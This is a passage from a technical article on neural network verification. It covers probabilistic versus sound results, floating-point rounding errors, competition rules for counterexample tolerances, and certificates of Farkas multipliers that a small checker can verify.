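"Verified" can also mean something weaker than a proof. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches near the extremes and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The method still earned full marks on TLLVerifyBench because its answers there happened to be right. NNV has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so it is worth checking which mode produced a result before relying on it.

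Checking the result with a second verifier gives some protection against bugs if the two don't share code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both compute their bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, so a bug in that library could affect both. ACT includes a different test, which runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the computed bounds. A value outside the bounds proves that the verifier has a bug, but the test can miss bugs.

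### Rounding errors

Most proofs in this field assume exact real numbers, while verification programs compute with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers. Each operation rounds its result, so a bound that should be 2.5000001 may come out as 2.4999999, and the program then wrongly reports that it has proved y ≤ 2.5.

Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe a PyRAT mode that rounds the lower end of a range down and the upper end up in every operation, so that the range always contains the exact result. The mode runs only on CPUs, so PyRAT's fast GPU runs don't have this protection. Users can also switch it off to save time.

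Even correctly rounded bounds hold only for the network as a mathematical function. The deployed network also rounds its calculations, and its output depends on the software and the order of operations, so the proof may not carry over if the property barely holds. The simplest precaution is to prove a slightly stronger property, such as y ≤ 2.49 instead of y ≤ 2.5, with a margin larger than the expected rounding error.

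Tolerances in checking counterexamples caused a similar problem. Earlier competitions accepted a violation if it met the constraints to within a small tolerance. In the example network, y ≤ 2 is true for every permitted input, but an input with x1 = 1.00005, just outside the square, gives y = 2.0001. Under the old rule, one tool could have received credit for proving the property and another for refuting it.

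In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly and computed the output in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues note that this makes borderline cases reproducible but can't settle them, because the reference output is also rounded.

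### Certificates that a small program can check

Fast verifiers are too complex to prove correct in practice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the alternative, in which the verifier produces a certificate for each answer and only the much simpler certificate checker has to be correct.

For a violation, the certificate is the input. For a proof by branch and bound, it consists of the tree of splits and a list of multipliers for every final case. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the conditions. Suppose the inequalities of a case are Ax ≤ b, and the verifier claims that g·x ≤ β. The multipliers λ prove the claim if

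- no multiplier is negative,
- λᵀA = gᵀ, so the weighted inequalities add up to g·x on the left,
- λᵀb ≤ β, so they add up to at most β on the right.

If a case contains no inputs, its certificate is a contradiction of the kind that Farkas' lemma provides. PICID also uses the lemma to shorten conflicts.

The three final cases of the example need very short certificates:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Weighted inequalities | Result |
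|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 1/2 of x1 ≤ 1, 1/2 of −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 times x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker also confirms that the cases cover the whole square and that z2 stays between −2 and 2, because the first row uses the triangle's upper line, which was computed for that range. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers. If a rounding error had changed the multiplier for x2 ≤ 1 in the second row from 1 to 0.9, the left side would add up to x1 + 0.9·x2, and the checker would reject the certificate.

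Multipliers are also short enough to check in exact fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes doing this for every step, including the cuts a verifier learns, so that nobody has to trust the solver. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* makes merging checkable too, with a rule that turns an inequality certified on both halves of a split into a lemma for the undivided case.

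SAT solvers have used certificates for longer than neural network verifiers, and their proof formats show how to keep a checker small. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) compares two of these formats. In one, the checker has to search for the earlier clauses that justify each step. In the other, each step lists those clauses in order, so the checker needs no search and is small enough to verify formally. Multipliers play the same role for neural networks. The verifier finds them by optimisation, and the checker then only has to multiply and add.

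Marabou was the first verifier in these sections to have a published proof mechanism. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that Marabou's checker walks through the tree, computing linear combinations and never dividing, which makes the arithmetic more stable. If a numerical error caused the verifier to close a case wrongly, the check of that case fails and the user gets a warning.

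The checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so it raised the same questions on a smaller scale. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. The new checker comes with formal guarantees, including a proof of the Farkas lemma.

Certificates take memory and time. A tree with a million final cases needs a million lists of multipliers, and no one knows a method that always gives short proofs. Finding one would settle a major open problem by showing that NP equals coNP. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that verifiers have to switch off some optimisations while recording a proof, because the proof format doesn't support them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) attributes much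 of the size to lemmas that the verifier records in case it needs them later. Its best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%.

The competition doesn't yet ask for a certificate for every claimed proof, but its organisers name this as a longer-term goal. Certificates would let the organisers check the winning tool's 1,982 proofs as directly as its 1,182 violations.
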